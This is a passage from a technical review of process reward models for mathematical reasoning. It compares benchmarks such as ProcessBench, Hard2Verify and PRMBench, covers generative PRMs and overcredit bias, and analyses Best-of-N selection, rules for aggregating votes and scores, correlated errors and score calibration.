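Like o1-mini, two open reasoning models scored higher than the 72-billion-parameter PRM on ProcessBench. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 averaged 83.5 and QwQ-32B averaged 83.7. Both models had been trained to solve problems by reinforcement learning, without step labels. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter base model to solve problems. Its ability to find errors improved along with its ability to solve problems, and often improved first.

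Feng and colleagues also sorted the 3,400 cases by whether the judge could solve the problem itself. QwQ-32B judged 83% of the solutions correctly when it could solve the problem and 72% when it could not. Qwen2.5-32B, an older model without QwQ-32B's kind of reasoning training, judged 73% and 31% correctly. A judge's average score therefore overstates how reliable it is on problems it can't solve. These results don't prove that solving a problem helps a model check it, because some problems are harder both to solve and to check.

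*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test that shows the differences between the judges more clearly. Mathematicians marked all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad-level problems. Most of the problems call for a proof or another open-ended answer. A step counts as correct only if the solution justifies it properly, and any step that depends on an earlier mistake counts as wrong.

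On the task of finding the first error, measured with the same F1 formula as ProcessBench, GPT-5 scored 69.7, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B scored 60.6, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored 37.3. GPT-5 had written some of the solutions it judged, which may have affected its result. Two other large general models scored below the Qwen PRM, GPT-4.1 at 21.3 and Llama-3.3-70B at 2.5, although the Llama model had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker models failed because they marked nearly every step as correct.

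All these judges date from 2024 and 2025, so current reasoning models would probably score higher. The existing scores are already high enough to show that a model does not need PRM training to find errors. The stronger reasons to use a PRM are that it is smaller and faster.

### PRMs that write before they score

Generative PRMs give a smaller model some of a judge's ability. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to check a solution one step at a time:

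1. The model writes an analysis of the step.
2. It writes a short program to test the step, and software runs the program.
3. The model reads the output and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the step is correct. The probability it gives to "Yes" is the step's score.
4. To vote, the model repeats the check eight times and averages the scores. A step that averages below 0.5 counts as wrong.

| GenPRM size | One check per step | Eight checks per step |
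|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| 7 billion | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| 32 billion | 77.6 | 82.6 |

These are average F1 scores on ProcessBench, where the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored 78.3. The 7-billion-parameter GenPRM beats it only with eight checks, which means writing eight critiques of every step, while the larger model makes a single pass. The section on deployment covers the cost of those critiques. The advantage also depends on the problems. With eight checks, the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM led by 76.8 to 71.1 on Omni-MATH but trailed by 81.0 to 87.3 on GSM8K. The smallest GenPRM scored higher than GPT-4o but far below the large Qwen PRM.

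Most of the improvement comes from the written analysis. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same 23,000 examples but giving its verdict immediately scored 60.0. With eight checks, a version that wrote and ran programs without any analysis scored 69.6, a version that wrote only the analysis scored 78.8, and a version that did both scored 80.5.

The analyses in GenPRM's training data came from QwQ-32B, which scored 83.7 as a judge in tests by Feng and colleagues, slightly more than the largest GenPRM with eight checks. Zhao and colleagues built GenPRM from versions of DeepSeek-R1 that could already reason at length. Without any PRM training, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 53.0 as a judge and the 32-billion-parameter version 76.7. With a single check, GenPRM scored 22 points higher at the smaller size but only 1 point higher at the larger. The two studies may have used different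 prompts and sampling, but the pattern suggests that this training mainly gives small models an ability that larger reasoning models already have.

ThinkPRM, which Khalifa and colleagues introduced in 2025, also reasons at length before it judges. According to Rahman and colleagues, PRMs of this type can match or beat ordinary PRMs trained on many more step labels. This advantage in training data does not establish that ThinkPRM performs as well as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen scorer.

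Adding a written critique before each verdict does not always help. In the ScalePRM experiments, it lowered the score from 67.5 to 65.7. Rahman and colleagues started from a general-purpose chat model, so their result may differ from GenPRM's because of how well the starting model could reason.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, describe a more recent generative PRM that also uses later steps. Its input for judging each step includes the whole solution and its own verdicts on the earlier steps. They note that reasoning models often try an approach, find a problem and go back, so a step that looks wrong by itself may still be useful. The PRM checks whether the step fits what came before, whether later steps make sensible use of it, whether it is valid in itself and whether it still helps solve the problem. In their analysis, adding the later steps cut the share of cases in which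 the PRM put the first error in the wrong place from 37.6% to 15.7%.

The 14-billion-parameter GPRM averaged 75.8 on ProcessBench. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues claim a lead of 5.4 points over strong baselines, but that lead is over a PRM that scored 70.4. The 7-billion-parameter GenPRM scored 74.3 in their own results, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored 2.5 points higher than GPRM. The largest GenPRM, from 2025, scored 82.6, well above the newer GPRM.

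### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Zheng and colleagues found a faulty step in 3.5% of GSM8K solutions with correct final answers. The share was 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. The solutions came from models from 2024 or earlier, so the rates for current generators may differ.

Best-of-N does not measure whether a PRM detects these flaws. A PRM that gives a high score to a flawed solution with the right answer gets full credit, while a stricter PRM may lose credit by selecting another candidate whose answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes tolerant PRMs look better than they are.

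They therefore tested PRMs on the ProcessBench solutions with right answers but faulty steps. Every open PRM from other teams found the error in less than half of the cases, and most in less than 30%. The smaller Qwen PRM averaged 53.9% and the larger one 58.1%. The table converts the reported percentages back into numbers of cases.

| Problem set | Cases | Found by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Found by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B |
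|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| MATH | 94 | 64 | 72 |
| OlympiadBench | 161 | 78 | 101 |
| Omni-MATH | 259 | 145 | 167 |
| All | 521 | 290 (56%) | 342 (66%) |

The published averages weight the four sets equally, so one GSM8K case changes an average by 3.6 points, nearly the whole 4.2-point gap between the two models. Pooling the cases gives a gap of 10 points, which is a better estimate of how much the larger model helps. The small GSM8K sample also raises the average for Skywork-PRM-7B, which found four of the seven errors in that set. Pooling lowers its average from 27.8% to about 17%.

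The better PRMs seem to locate errors about as well in solutions with right answers as in flawed solutions overall. On Omni-MATH, the 72-billion-parameter model located 64.5% of the errors in right-answer solutions and 64.8% of the errors in all flawed solutions. The figures were 76.6% and 74.2% on MATH, but 62.7% and 67.9% on OlympiadBench. The Qwen team's PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data did worse when the answer was right. On MATH, it located 9.6% of the errors in right-answer solutions, against 18.9% in all flawed solutions. This is consistent with its Monte Carlo labels, which rate a step by whether continuations from it reach the right answer.

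Some PRMs seem to base their scores more on the answer than on the reasoning. The final step of a solution usually states the answer, and four of the older PRMs, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B, gave that step the lowest score more than 40% of the time. The two Qwen PRMs did this much less often.

### Redundant, circular and incomplete steps

PRMBench, which Song and colleagues released in 2025, tests process reward models on every step of a solution and includes faults that ProcessBench barely covers. A language model inserted the faults into correct solutions from PRM800K, and people checked the results. The test categories fall into three groups. Simplicity covers redundant steps and circular reasoning. Soundness covers false statements, contradictions and misplaced confidence. Sensitivity covers missing conditions, subtly misleading steps and the ability to accept different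 valid solutions to one problem.

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 71.0 on soundness but only 52.1 on simplicity. A redundant step is usually true, so a PRM that has learned to check correctness is unlikely to mark it down. The model's sensitivity score of 75.5 is inflated because it includes 99.7 for accepting different valid solutions, a test on which almost every scorer does well. The model scored 57.7 on missing conditions.

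GPRM did much better here than its ProcessBench result suggests. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 74.6 overall, compared with 65.5 for the smaller Qwen PRM and 66.8 for GPT-4o. It scored 67.2 on simplicity, 15 points more than the Qwen model. Seeing the later steps may help, because a step is easier to recognize as redundant when you can see that nothing later depends on it.

Pandit and colleagues caution that errors inserted by a model may not resemble those that generators make on their own. PRMBench is therefore better evidence of which kinds of error a PRM overlooks than of how often it will miss errors in practice.

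### Overcredit bias

Agrawal and colleagues use the term overcredit bias for a PRM's tendency to give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. On PRMBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95.4% of the correct steps but also 69.3% of the wrong ones. This false-positive rate is probably due partly to PRMBench's broad definition of a wrong step, because the same model found most of the first errors in ProcessBench.

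Researchers trace PRMs' bias toward marking steps correct partly to unbalanced training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the full solutions are, because a wrong solution usually contains several good steps before its first mistake. The usual training method classifies each step separately as correct or incorrect, so a PRM can do fairly well by labeling uncertain steps correct.

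Not every scorer has this tendency. ThinkPRM accepted about 49% of the wrong steps in the same comparison, and GenPRM only 26%, but GenPRM also rejected nearly half of the correct ones. GenPRM scored 50.5 overall in that comparison, whereas Zhang, Jiao and colleagues report 67.4 for the same 7-billion-parameter model. A gap that large suggests that the two teams ran the model differently, so the GenPRM figures should be read with caution.

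False positives matter because they limit the accuracy of Best-of-N however many solutions the generator writes. Suppose a scorer accepts or rejects whole solutions, and Best-of-N returns one of the accepted ones at random. If a share p of the solutions is correct, and the scorer accepts all of those and a share α of the wrong ones, the chance of returning a correct solution approaches p / (p + (1 − p)α) as N grows. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.4, that limit is 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%.

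If the scorer instead rejects some correct solutions but never accepts a wrong one, a larger N eventually makes up for the loss. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false negatives only slow the search down, but this holds only when there are no false positives. If the scorer in the example also rejected a fifth of the correct solutions, the limit would fall from 71% to 67%.

Their correction, PRISM (a name that several unrelated 2026 papers also use), trains the PRM on pairs of steps, one good and one bad, that follow the same beginning. In the flamingo problem, the two versions of the second step might give 12 and 18 as the number of pink flamingos. The training loss, −log σ(r₊ − r₋), depends only on the difference between the good step's score, r₊, and the bad step's score, r₋. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. With scores of 0.85 and 0.80 the loss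 is 0.67, and lowering the bad step's score to 0.20 reduces it to 0.42.

PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. The researchers brought the total to about 220,000 by taking later steps from the same solution and treating them as bad continuations. In the flamingo problem, a bad continuation could be the final answer stated right after the first step. Such a step may be true, so the PRM learns to penalize skipping ahead as well as mistakes.

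Training starts with pairs that the PRM already separates well and moves on to pairs with closer scores. Pairs in which the PRM scored the bad step higher are the clearest examples of overcredit, but the researchers dropped them because they made training unstable.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | PRMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
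| Usual loss, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
| Pair loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% | 67.0 |
| Full method | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

The loss function matters more than the extra data, since the pair loss with 12,000 examples reduced false positives more than the usual loss with 132,000. The full method cut the false positive rate by 22 points, but the PRM still accepted nearly half of the wrong steps and rejected three times as many correct steps as before.

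The method helped less on ProcessBench, where it mostly made the PRM stricter without making it much better at telling flawed solutions from sound ones. On the MATH problems, the PRM located 72.6% of errors, up from 67.0%, but passed only 82.0% of sound solutions, down from 91.1%. F1 barely changed on MATH, from 77.2 to 77.0, while it rose by 0.6 points on GSM8K and fell by one to two points on the two harder sets. These ProcessBench results do not support the claim in Agrawal and colleagues' abstract that the method improves F1 on both benchmarks.

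## How well do the scores pick out correct final answers?

A PRM can miss many faulty steps and still choose answers well, because Best-of-N only requires the top-scoring solution to end in the right answer. The most detailed results come from a Best-of-8 test by Zhang and colleagues, which used a 7-billion-parameter generator and seven benchmarks. They ranked solutions by the product of their step scores. The last column of the table shows what share of the 8.5-point gap between majority voting and pass@8 each scorer closed.

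| Method | Average accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 66.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6% | 16% |
| 72-billion-parameter ORM | 68.9% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3% | 36% |
| Pass@8 | 74.7% | 100% |

Even the best scorer closed only about a third of the gap. On average, for about 5% of the problems, the generator had written a correct answer but the scorer chose a wrong one.

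The seven open PRMs from other teams were less accurate than majority voting, even though using them means running a second model. Their average accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 64.9%, and none rose above 65.6% when Zhang and colleagues scored each solution by its lowest or last step score instead of the product of its step scores.

Size made more difference than the type of scorer. The larger Qwen PRM beat the smaller one by 1.7 points but beat the ORM of its own size by only 0.4, and the ORM did better on four of the seven benchmarks. Much of the PRM's lead came from MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions. Without that benchmark, both 72-billion-parameter scorers average 67.3%. Multiple choice also inflates the pass@8 ceiling, because eight varied attempts at a question with four options will often include the right letter by luck.

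### Larger pools and a stronger generator

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 64 solutions per problem on six benchmarks. Majority voting averaged 56.3% and pass@64 averaged 76.3%. The 72-billion-parameter PRM averaged 59.2%, about 14% of the way from majority voting to pass@64, and the ORM averaged 60.5%. The smaller PRM averaged 56.1%, just below majority voting.

The ORM's lead in this test depends on one small benchmark, the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, of which the ORM got 11 right and the PRM 7. The PRM leads by a point when averaged over the other five benchmarks.

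The scorers helped less when the generator had 72 billion parameters. Majority voting averaged 70.2% on the original seven benchmarks, compared with 70.7% for the large PRM, 70.8% for the ORM and 69.9% for the small PRM. The small PRM scored below majority voting because of MMLU STEM, where it got 76.4% and majority voting got 84.9%. On the other six benchmarks, both PRMs averaged 68.8%, one point above majority voting.

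General language models can also choose among solutions. Zhang and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, mark every step, then picked the solution with the highest share of correct steps. This method averaged 65.3% with the smaller generator. When the same model instead compared solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament, it averaged 67.6%, the same as the small PRM. Direct comparison worked better, perhaps because solutions can easily tie on the share of correct steps.

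Step scores can also guide the generator while it writes, which is harder to do with an ORM. In another experiment, a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model proposed eight versions of each next step, and the program kept the one with the highest PRM score. The large PRM reached 66.6% this way, about the same as the 66.5% that the ORM reached by choosing among eight complete solutions. The search never returned to an earlier step, so it could not recover from a bad choice. Zhang and colleagues suggest that value models would suit this kind of search better, because the step that looks most correct is not always the one most likely to lead to the answer.

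### What Best-of-N rewards

Best-of-N accuracy is a fair measure for someone who only wants the right answer, but it counts right answers reached through faulty steps as fully correct, as explained in the previous section.

Zhang and colleagues argue that tuning process reward models (PRMs) for Best-of-N pushes them towards judging outcomes. When a solution's score is the product or minimum of its step scores, the lowest step score has the most influence on the ranking. Four of the older PRMs gave the lowest score to the final step, which contains the answer, more than 40% of the time. If the lowest score fell on a random step, the final step of an eight-step solution would get it 12.5% of the time. These PRMs therefore work much like outcome reward models (ORMs).

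The results for the last-step rule allow a rough check of this claim. With Skywork-PRM-7B, ignoring every score except the last raised accuracy from 64.8% to 65.6%, so the earlier scores did not help selection. With EurusPRM-Stage1, another of the four, doing the same lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.8%, so its earlier scores did help, even though its lowest score was so often the last one.

The Qwen PRMs depend more, though not entirely, on the steps. Under the last-step rule, the smaller one falls to 66.1% and loses its lead over majority voting. The larger one falls only to 68.5% and keeps 2.3 points of its 3.1-point lead.

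### How much the aggregation rule matters

PRMs are harder to compare because the best rule for turning step scores into a solution score varies between them. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports that its new scorer slightly outperformed Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on MATH-500, averaged over six generators and pools of 8 to 128 solutions. But the comparison used the last-step score for every PRM, and that rule suits the Qwen PRMs least. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) instead chooses a rule for each scorer. In its trials, the minimum score worked better than the mean for an ordinary PRM, while the final score worked best for a scorer trained to estimate value.

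*StrictPRMBench*, published in October 2026, isolates the effect of the rule by holding the solutions and step scores fixed. It uses seven scorers and 32 solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview for each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500. Its main test, described earlier, counts how often deleting a step from a solution changes the choice.

If a solution's four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, removing the third step raises the product of the scores from 0.45 to 0.65, but the geometric mean only from 0.82 to 0.87. Rescoring the shortened solution can offset this gain, because the PRM may give lower scores when a step is missing.

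The selection changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by an average of 9.6 percentage points across the 14 combinations of scorer and benchmark. The difference was statistically significant in 11 of the 14 combinations. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, it was small and not significant on either GSM8K (0.7 points) or MATH-500 (1.3 points).

The effect on accuracy was even smaller. On the unedited solutions, the Qwen PRM selected correct answers for 447 of 500 GSM8K problems with either the product or the geometric mean. On MATH-500, it selected 372 correct answers with the product and 369 with the geometric mean. The two rules selected different solutions for 216 of the MATH-500 problems, but only 13 of those problems had one right answer and one wrong answer. This test could not rule out a difference of up to two percentage points.

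Raters saw a difference between the selected solutions mainly in the edited cases. When deletions led the geometric mean and the product to select different solutions, most raters preferred the geometric mean's choice in 113 of 200 cases and the product's in one, and had no preference in most of the others. For unedited solutions, most raters had no preference in 374 of 420 comparisons. The geometric mean is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who wants complete derivations, but there is no good evidence that it selects more correct answers.

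### Weighing scores against votes

Best-of-N ignores how many solutions agree, and majority voting ignores the scores. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derived a rule that uses both. They consider a single problem for which the solutions contain m different final answers, and look for the most probable one given all the answers and scores. The derivation needs four assumptions:

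1. Before anyone looks at the solutions, each of the m answers is equally likely to be right.
2. Given the right answer, the solutions are independent of one another.
3. The score of a solution does not depend on the other solutions.
4. The generator gives the right answer with probability q and each of the m − 1 wrong answers with the same probability, (1 − q)/(m − 1).

Suppose that a particular answer is right. Then every solution that ends in it is correct, and every other solution is wrong. The probability of the observed answers and scores is a product with one factor for each solution, and its logarithm is a sum. After dropping the terms that are the same for every candidate answer, each solution contributes a weight to its own answer:

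w = ln[f₁(s) / f₀(s)] + ln[q(m − 1) / (1 − q)]

Here s is the solution's score, f₁(s) is how often correct solutions get that score, and f₀(s) is how often wrong ones do. The rule adds up the weights for each answer and returns the answer with the largest total.

The first term is the evidence from the PRM. It depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common a score is among correct solutions than among wrong ones. If wrong solutions get a score of 0.5 five times as often as correct ones, the ratio is 0.2 and the term is negative, so a solution with that score counts against its own answer.

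The second term is the evidence from the generator. It is positive if the generator gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, which under the fourth assumption means that q is greater than 1/m. In that case, the rule reduces to majority voting if the scores carry no information. If q is below 1/m, each vote counts against its answer.

If a problem has two candidate answers and the generator is right half the time, the generator term is ln(0.5 × 1 / 0.5) = 0, so only the scores matter. In this example, answer A appears twice, each time with a score of 0.5 and a likelihood ratio of 0.2. Answer B appears once, with a score of 0.9 and a likelihood ratio of 4.

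| Rule | Total for A | Total for B | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 2 | 1 | A |
| Weighted voting | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.9 | A |
| Optimal weights | 2 × ln 0.2 = −3.22 | ln 4 = 1.39 | B |

The odds favor B by 4 to 0.2 × 0.2, or 100 to 1. Ordinary weighted voting gets this wrong because it gives every solution a positive weight, so an answer can win by having many poor solutions.

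Best-of-3 would also return B here, but it differs from the formula when several good solutions agree. If both solutions for A had scored 0.85 with a ratio of 3, their total would be 2 × ln 3 = 2.20, and the formula would return A, while best-of-3 would still return B.

### Testing the weights

Nobody knows q or the two score distributions for a new problem. Kuang and colleagues therefore estimated weights from a calibration set of problems with known answers. One method estimates f₁, f₀ and q separately. Two simpler methods use s − b or logit(s) − logit(b) as the weight, where logit(s) = ln[s/(1 − s)]. Both choose the offset b that gives the most correct answers on the calibration set, and scores below b get negative weights. In the example above, the weight s − b with b = 0.6 gives A a total of −0.2 and B a total of 0.3.

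They tested the methods on all 35 pairings of five generators with seven PRMs. On average, the logit weights matched ordinary weighted voting with 37.1% of the computation on MATH training problems and 21.3% on MATH-500. For the training problems, that is about 12 solutions per problem instead of 32. The table shows accuracy on the training problems for four of the PRMs, with 32 solutions per problem, averaged over the five generators.

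| PRM | Majority voting | Best-of-32 | Weighted voting | Logit weights | Label-fitted "Optimal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 57.1% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 62.6% | 65.3% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 57.1% | 58.9% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 57.1% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 57.6% | 61.7% |

Calibration helped most with PRMs whose scores were informative but badly scaled for voting. It did little for the PRM trained on PRM800K, which ended half a point above majority voting.

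Accuracy rises very slowly once there are a dozen or more solutions, so a small improvement in the rule can replace many extra samples. This makes the savings in computation sound larger than the gains in accuracy. On MATH-500 with 112 solutions, the logit weights beat ordinary weighted voting by 2.4 points with the Qwen PRM, but by less than one point with three other PRMs, and trailed by 0.1 points with the PRM800K one. With the Qwen PRM, plain Best-of-N did better than weighted voting and came within 0.6 points of the logit weights. The average savings therefore probably overstate the benefit for someone who already uses Best-of-N with a good PRM.

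The main evidence for negative weights comes from using s − b as the weight. The search covered values of the offset b from −1 to 1, and the best value was above zero for all five generators. The best value differed between generators, so a user who changes the generator would need to recalibrate b.

The method closest to the theory, which estimates each part of the formula separately, did worse than the two simple ones. With the Qwen PRM, it gave 60.2%, slightly less than ordinary weighted voting. Kuang and colleagues attribute this to differences between problems. A score that indicates a mistake on one problem may be normal on another, and their estimates of q were off by more than 0.2 on average for most PRMs. They also tried and failed to train a model to predict the right weights for each problem.

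### The label-fitted bound

The "Optimal" column shows what the formula achieves when it uses the correct answers to the test problems. For each problem, Kuang and colleagues set q to the true share of correct solutions and estimated f₁ and f₀ from the candidate solutions themselves. They present the result as a tighter upper bound than pass@N because it accounts for how well the PRM separates correct from wrong solutions.

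It is a doubtful guide to what a PRM could achieve, because much of the information comes from the labels. Suppose seven of eight solutions agree on a wrong answer, one gives the right answer, and the PRM's scores are useless. The true q is 1/8, so the generator term is ln(1/7) = −1.95. The wrong answer totals −13.6 and the right one −1.95, so the right answer is chosen without any useful information from the PRM. With two candidate answers, knowing q is enough to identify the right one unless the vote is tied.

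A simulation by Kuang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They replaced the PRM with artificial scores drawn from one distribution for correct solutions and another for wrong ones, and used the same two distributions for every problem. Differences between problems could therefore no longer cause errors in estimating f₁ and f₀. The label-fitted version of the formula still reached 61.9%, compared with 57.1% for the practical version. Most of this 4.8-point gap must come from information about each problem that the labels contain and no PRM score does. The gap between the last two columns of the table therefore does not measure how much calibration could improve.

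### When solutions share their mistakes

Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumptions are simplifications. Samples from one generator are independent in the narrow sense that each starts from the same problem with fresh random choices. The fourth assumption, that wrong answers are equally likely, fails most clearly, because a misleading problem leads many attempts to the same wrong answer.

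Suppose a generator gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and one of three other wrong answers the remaining 20%. Majority voting becomes more likely to fail as the number of samples grows. The formula assumes that each of the four wrong answers has a probability of 17.5%, so its generator term is ln(0.3 × 4 / 0.7) = 0.54. Because this term is positive, the formula counts every repetition of the most common wrong answer as evidence for it, and only the PRM's scores can correct this.

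*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) finds that when small models answer hard science questions, a majority vote over 64 samples is less accurate than a single sample on most of the questions. Neither the level of agreement among the samples nor the generator's token-level uncertainty could identify these questions reliably enough to prevent the loss of accuracy.

Reasoning may make models more likely to repeat the same wrong answer, which can mislead a majority vote. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off across five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. Althoubi also tried using the models' own confidence to improve the vote, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark significantly beat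 plain majority voting. This result does not rule out gains from PRM scores, which add information from a second model.

A common way to express the loss from shared errors is an effective number of votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives it as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent votes and thirty-two count as 3.1. The effective number cannot exceed 3.3, however many attempts are added.

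This correlation can have different causes. If some problems are harder than others, errors will coincide across a benchmark even when the attempts at each problem are independent. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) separates the agreement that comes from a preference for one wrong answer from any further dependence between samples. The distinction matters for the formula because better estimates of which wrong answers a model tends to give would address the preference but not the dependence.

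The third assumption, about the scores, fails when a PRM repeatedly overrates the same mistake. If three solutions contain that mistake and each gets a score with a likelihood ratio of 4, the formula multiplies the ratios to get 4³, or 64 to 1. But because the PRM made the same error each time, the three scores together may be little stronger evidence than one.

Reweighting does not easily correct this kind of dependence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged the same items, but their errors overlapped so much that they amounted to about 2.2 independent votes. On one language-understanding test, the panel's accuracy was 22 points below what independent judges would have achieved, and weighting the judges by accuracy recovered only 0.2 points. A panel of judges differs from one PRM that scores many solutions, but in both cases weights cannot add information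 that the votes lack.

### Simpler hybrid rules

Hybrid rules combine votes and scores without estimating probabilities. Han and colleagues propose two, both of which use a solution's lowest step score as its overall score. The Hybrid Majority Reward vote returns the most frequent answer if at least half of the solutions agree on it, and otherwise the answer of the highest-scoring solution. The Weighted Reward-Frequency vote calculates each answer's average score and frequency, rescales both so that the lowest value among the answers is 0 and the highest is 1, and adds them with equal weight.

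The two rules can disagree on the earlier flamingo example, where four of eight attempts end in 30, three in the correct answer, 24, and one in 36. Half of the attempts agree on 30, so the first rule returns it without using the PRM. Suppose the average scores are 0.3 for 30, 0.8 for 24 and 0.2 for 36. After rescaling, 24 has a score of 1 and a frequency of 0.67, for a weighted total of 0.83. The answer 30 has a score of 0.17 and a frequency of 1, for a total of 0.58, so the second rule returns 24.

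Rescaling works poorly when there are only two candidate answers. If one has more votes and the other has the higher average score, each gets a 1 on one measure and a 0 on the other, so they tie however large the differences are. Answers A and B in the previous example would tie, although the odds favour B by 100 to 1.

Han and colleagues tested both rules with three PRMs on MATH-500 and on 400 altered versions of GSM8K problems, using up to 128 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both rules did better than majority voting and than choosing the highest-scoring solution, and the second rule was usually more robust. The gains were largest where the PRM alone did worse than majority voting.

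On more than half of the MATH-500 problems, all 128 solutions were correct, so the choice of rule made no difference there and the gains came from the other problems. Majority voting was reliable when the correct answer appeared more than 60 times, but it often failed when the answer appeared fewer than 20 times. The PRM found some of these rare correct answers, but it also made mistakes on problems where majority voting succeeded. The hybrid rules removed many of those mistakes, and the second hybrid rule did better than the first when the correct answer appeared 20 to 40 times.

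Han and colleagues found both rules most effective when majority voting did at least about as well as the PRM, and they warn that adding the vote can lower accuracy when voting does poorly. A user with a strong PRM and a generator that often repeats the same mistake may therefore get better results from the scores alone.

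## Can a score be read as the probability of being right?

A PRM's score usually can't be read as the probability of being right unless someone first corrects it for the generator in use. Current PRMs tend to give scores that are too high, even when they rank solutions correctly.

Suppose a generator would finish four partial solutions correctly 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time, and a PRM scores them 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. The PRM ranks them perfectly, but its average score is 0.875, while the average chance of success is 0.25. This gap does no harm in Best-of-N or beam search, because both use only the order of the scores. Beam search extends several partial solutions one step at a time and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

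Other uses depend on the actual values of the scores. A system that abstains when the score is below 0.5 would continue with all four solutions, although each will probably fail. A user could find a better threshold by checking scores on problems with known answers, but would have to repeat this for each new generator or kind of problem.

Poor calibration also causes trouble when the score determines how many more solutions to sample. If a score of 0.80 were the true chance of success, at least one of three attempts would be correct 99% of the time. If the true chance is 10%, that falls to 27%, and reaching 99% takes 44 attempts.

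### Measuring the overconfidence

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compared PRM scores with the success rates of six generators. Each generator wrote eight solutions per problem, then eight continuations from the end of every step in those solutions. The share of continuations that reached the known answer served as the true success rate at that step. Researchers make Monte Carlo labels the same way, except that here the continuations came from the generator under test.

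The generators were two Llama models, two Qwen models, and two models trained to reason on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The test problems were MATH-500 and the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The main scorer was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The table gives the expected calibration error before and after the correction described below.

| Generator | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
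|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Most of the error is overestimation. On AIME, scores that were too high accounted for more than 96% of the squared error with every generator.

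Park and colleagues conclude that the overconfidence is worst with weak generators and hard problems. Their figures support this for weak generators on MATH-500, where the two Llama models have the largest errors, but on AIME the weakest generator has the smallest error. It solves almost no AIME problems, so its error of 0.24 implies an average score of roughly 0.24. By the same reasoning, the average score is about 0.65 for R1-Qwen-7B, which solves 14% of the problems. The weakest model's mistakes were probably easier for the PRM to detect.

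Part of the gap is because the Qwen PRM was trained to judge whether a step is correct, not whether the generator will succeed. The results therefore cast more doubt on reading its scores as success probabilities than on its judgment of steps. However, the Math-Shepherd PRM, which was trained on sampled continuations, also overestimated the chance of success.

### Correcting the scores

The simplest corrections apply the same rule to every score, so two steps with the same score get the same corrected value. Temperature scaling divides the scorer's two output numbers by a constant before the softmax, which pulls extreme scores towards 0.5. Isotonic regression and histogram binning replace each score with a success rate estimated from steps whose outcomes are known. All three methods often worked for weak generators, whose steps were consistently scored too high, but generally failed on AIME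 after being fitted on MATH.

Park and colleagues instead fine-tuned the PRM itself, so that the correction could also depend on the problem and the steps. They replaced its single output with three, which estimate the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success rate. The training data came from 500 problems in the MATH training set.

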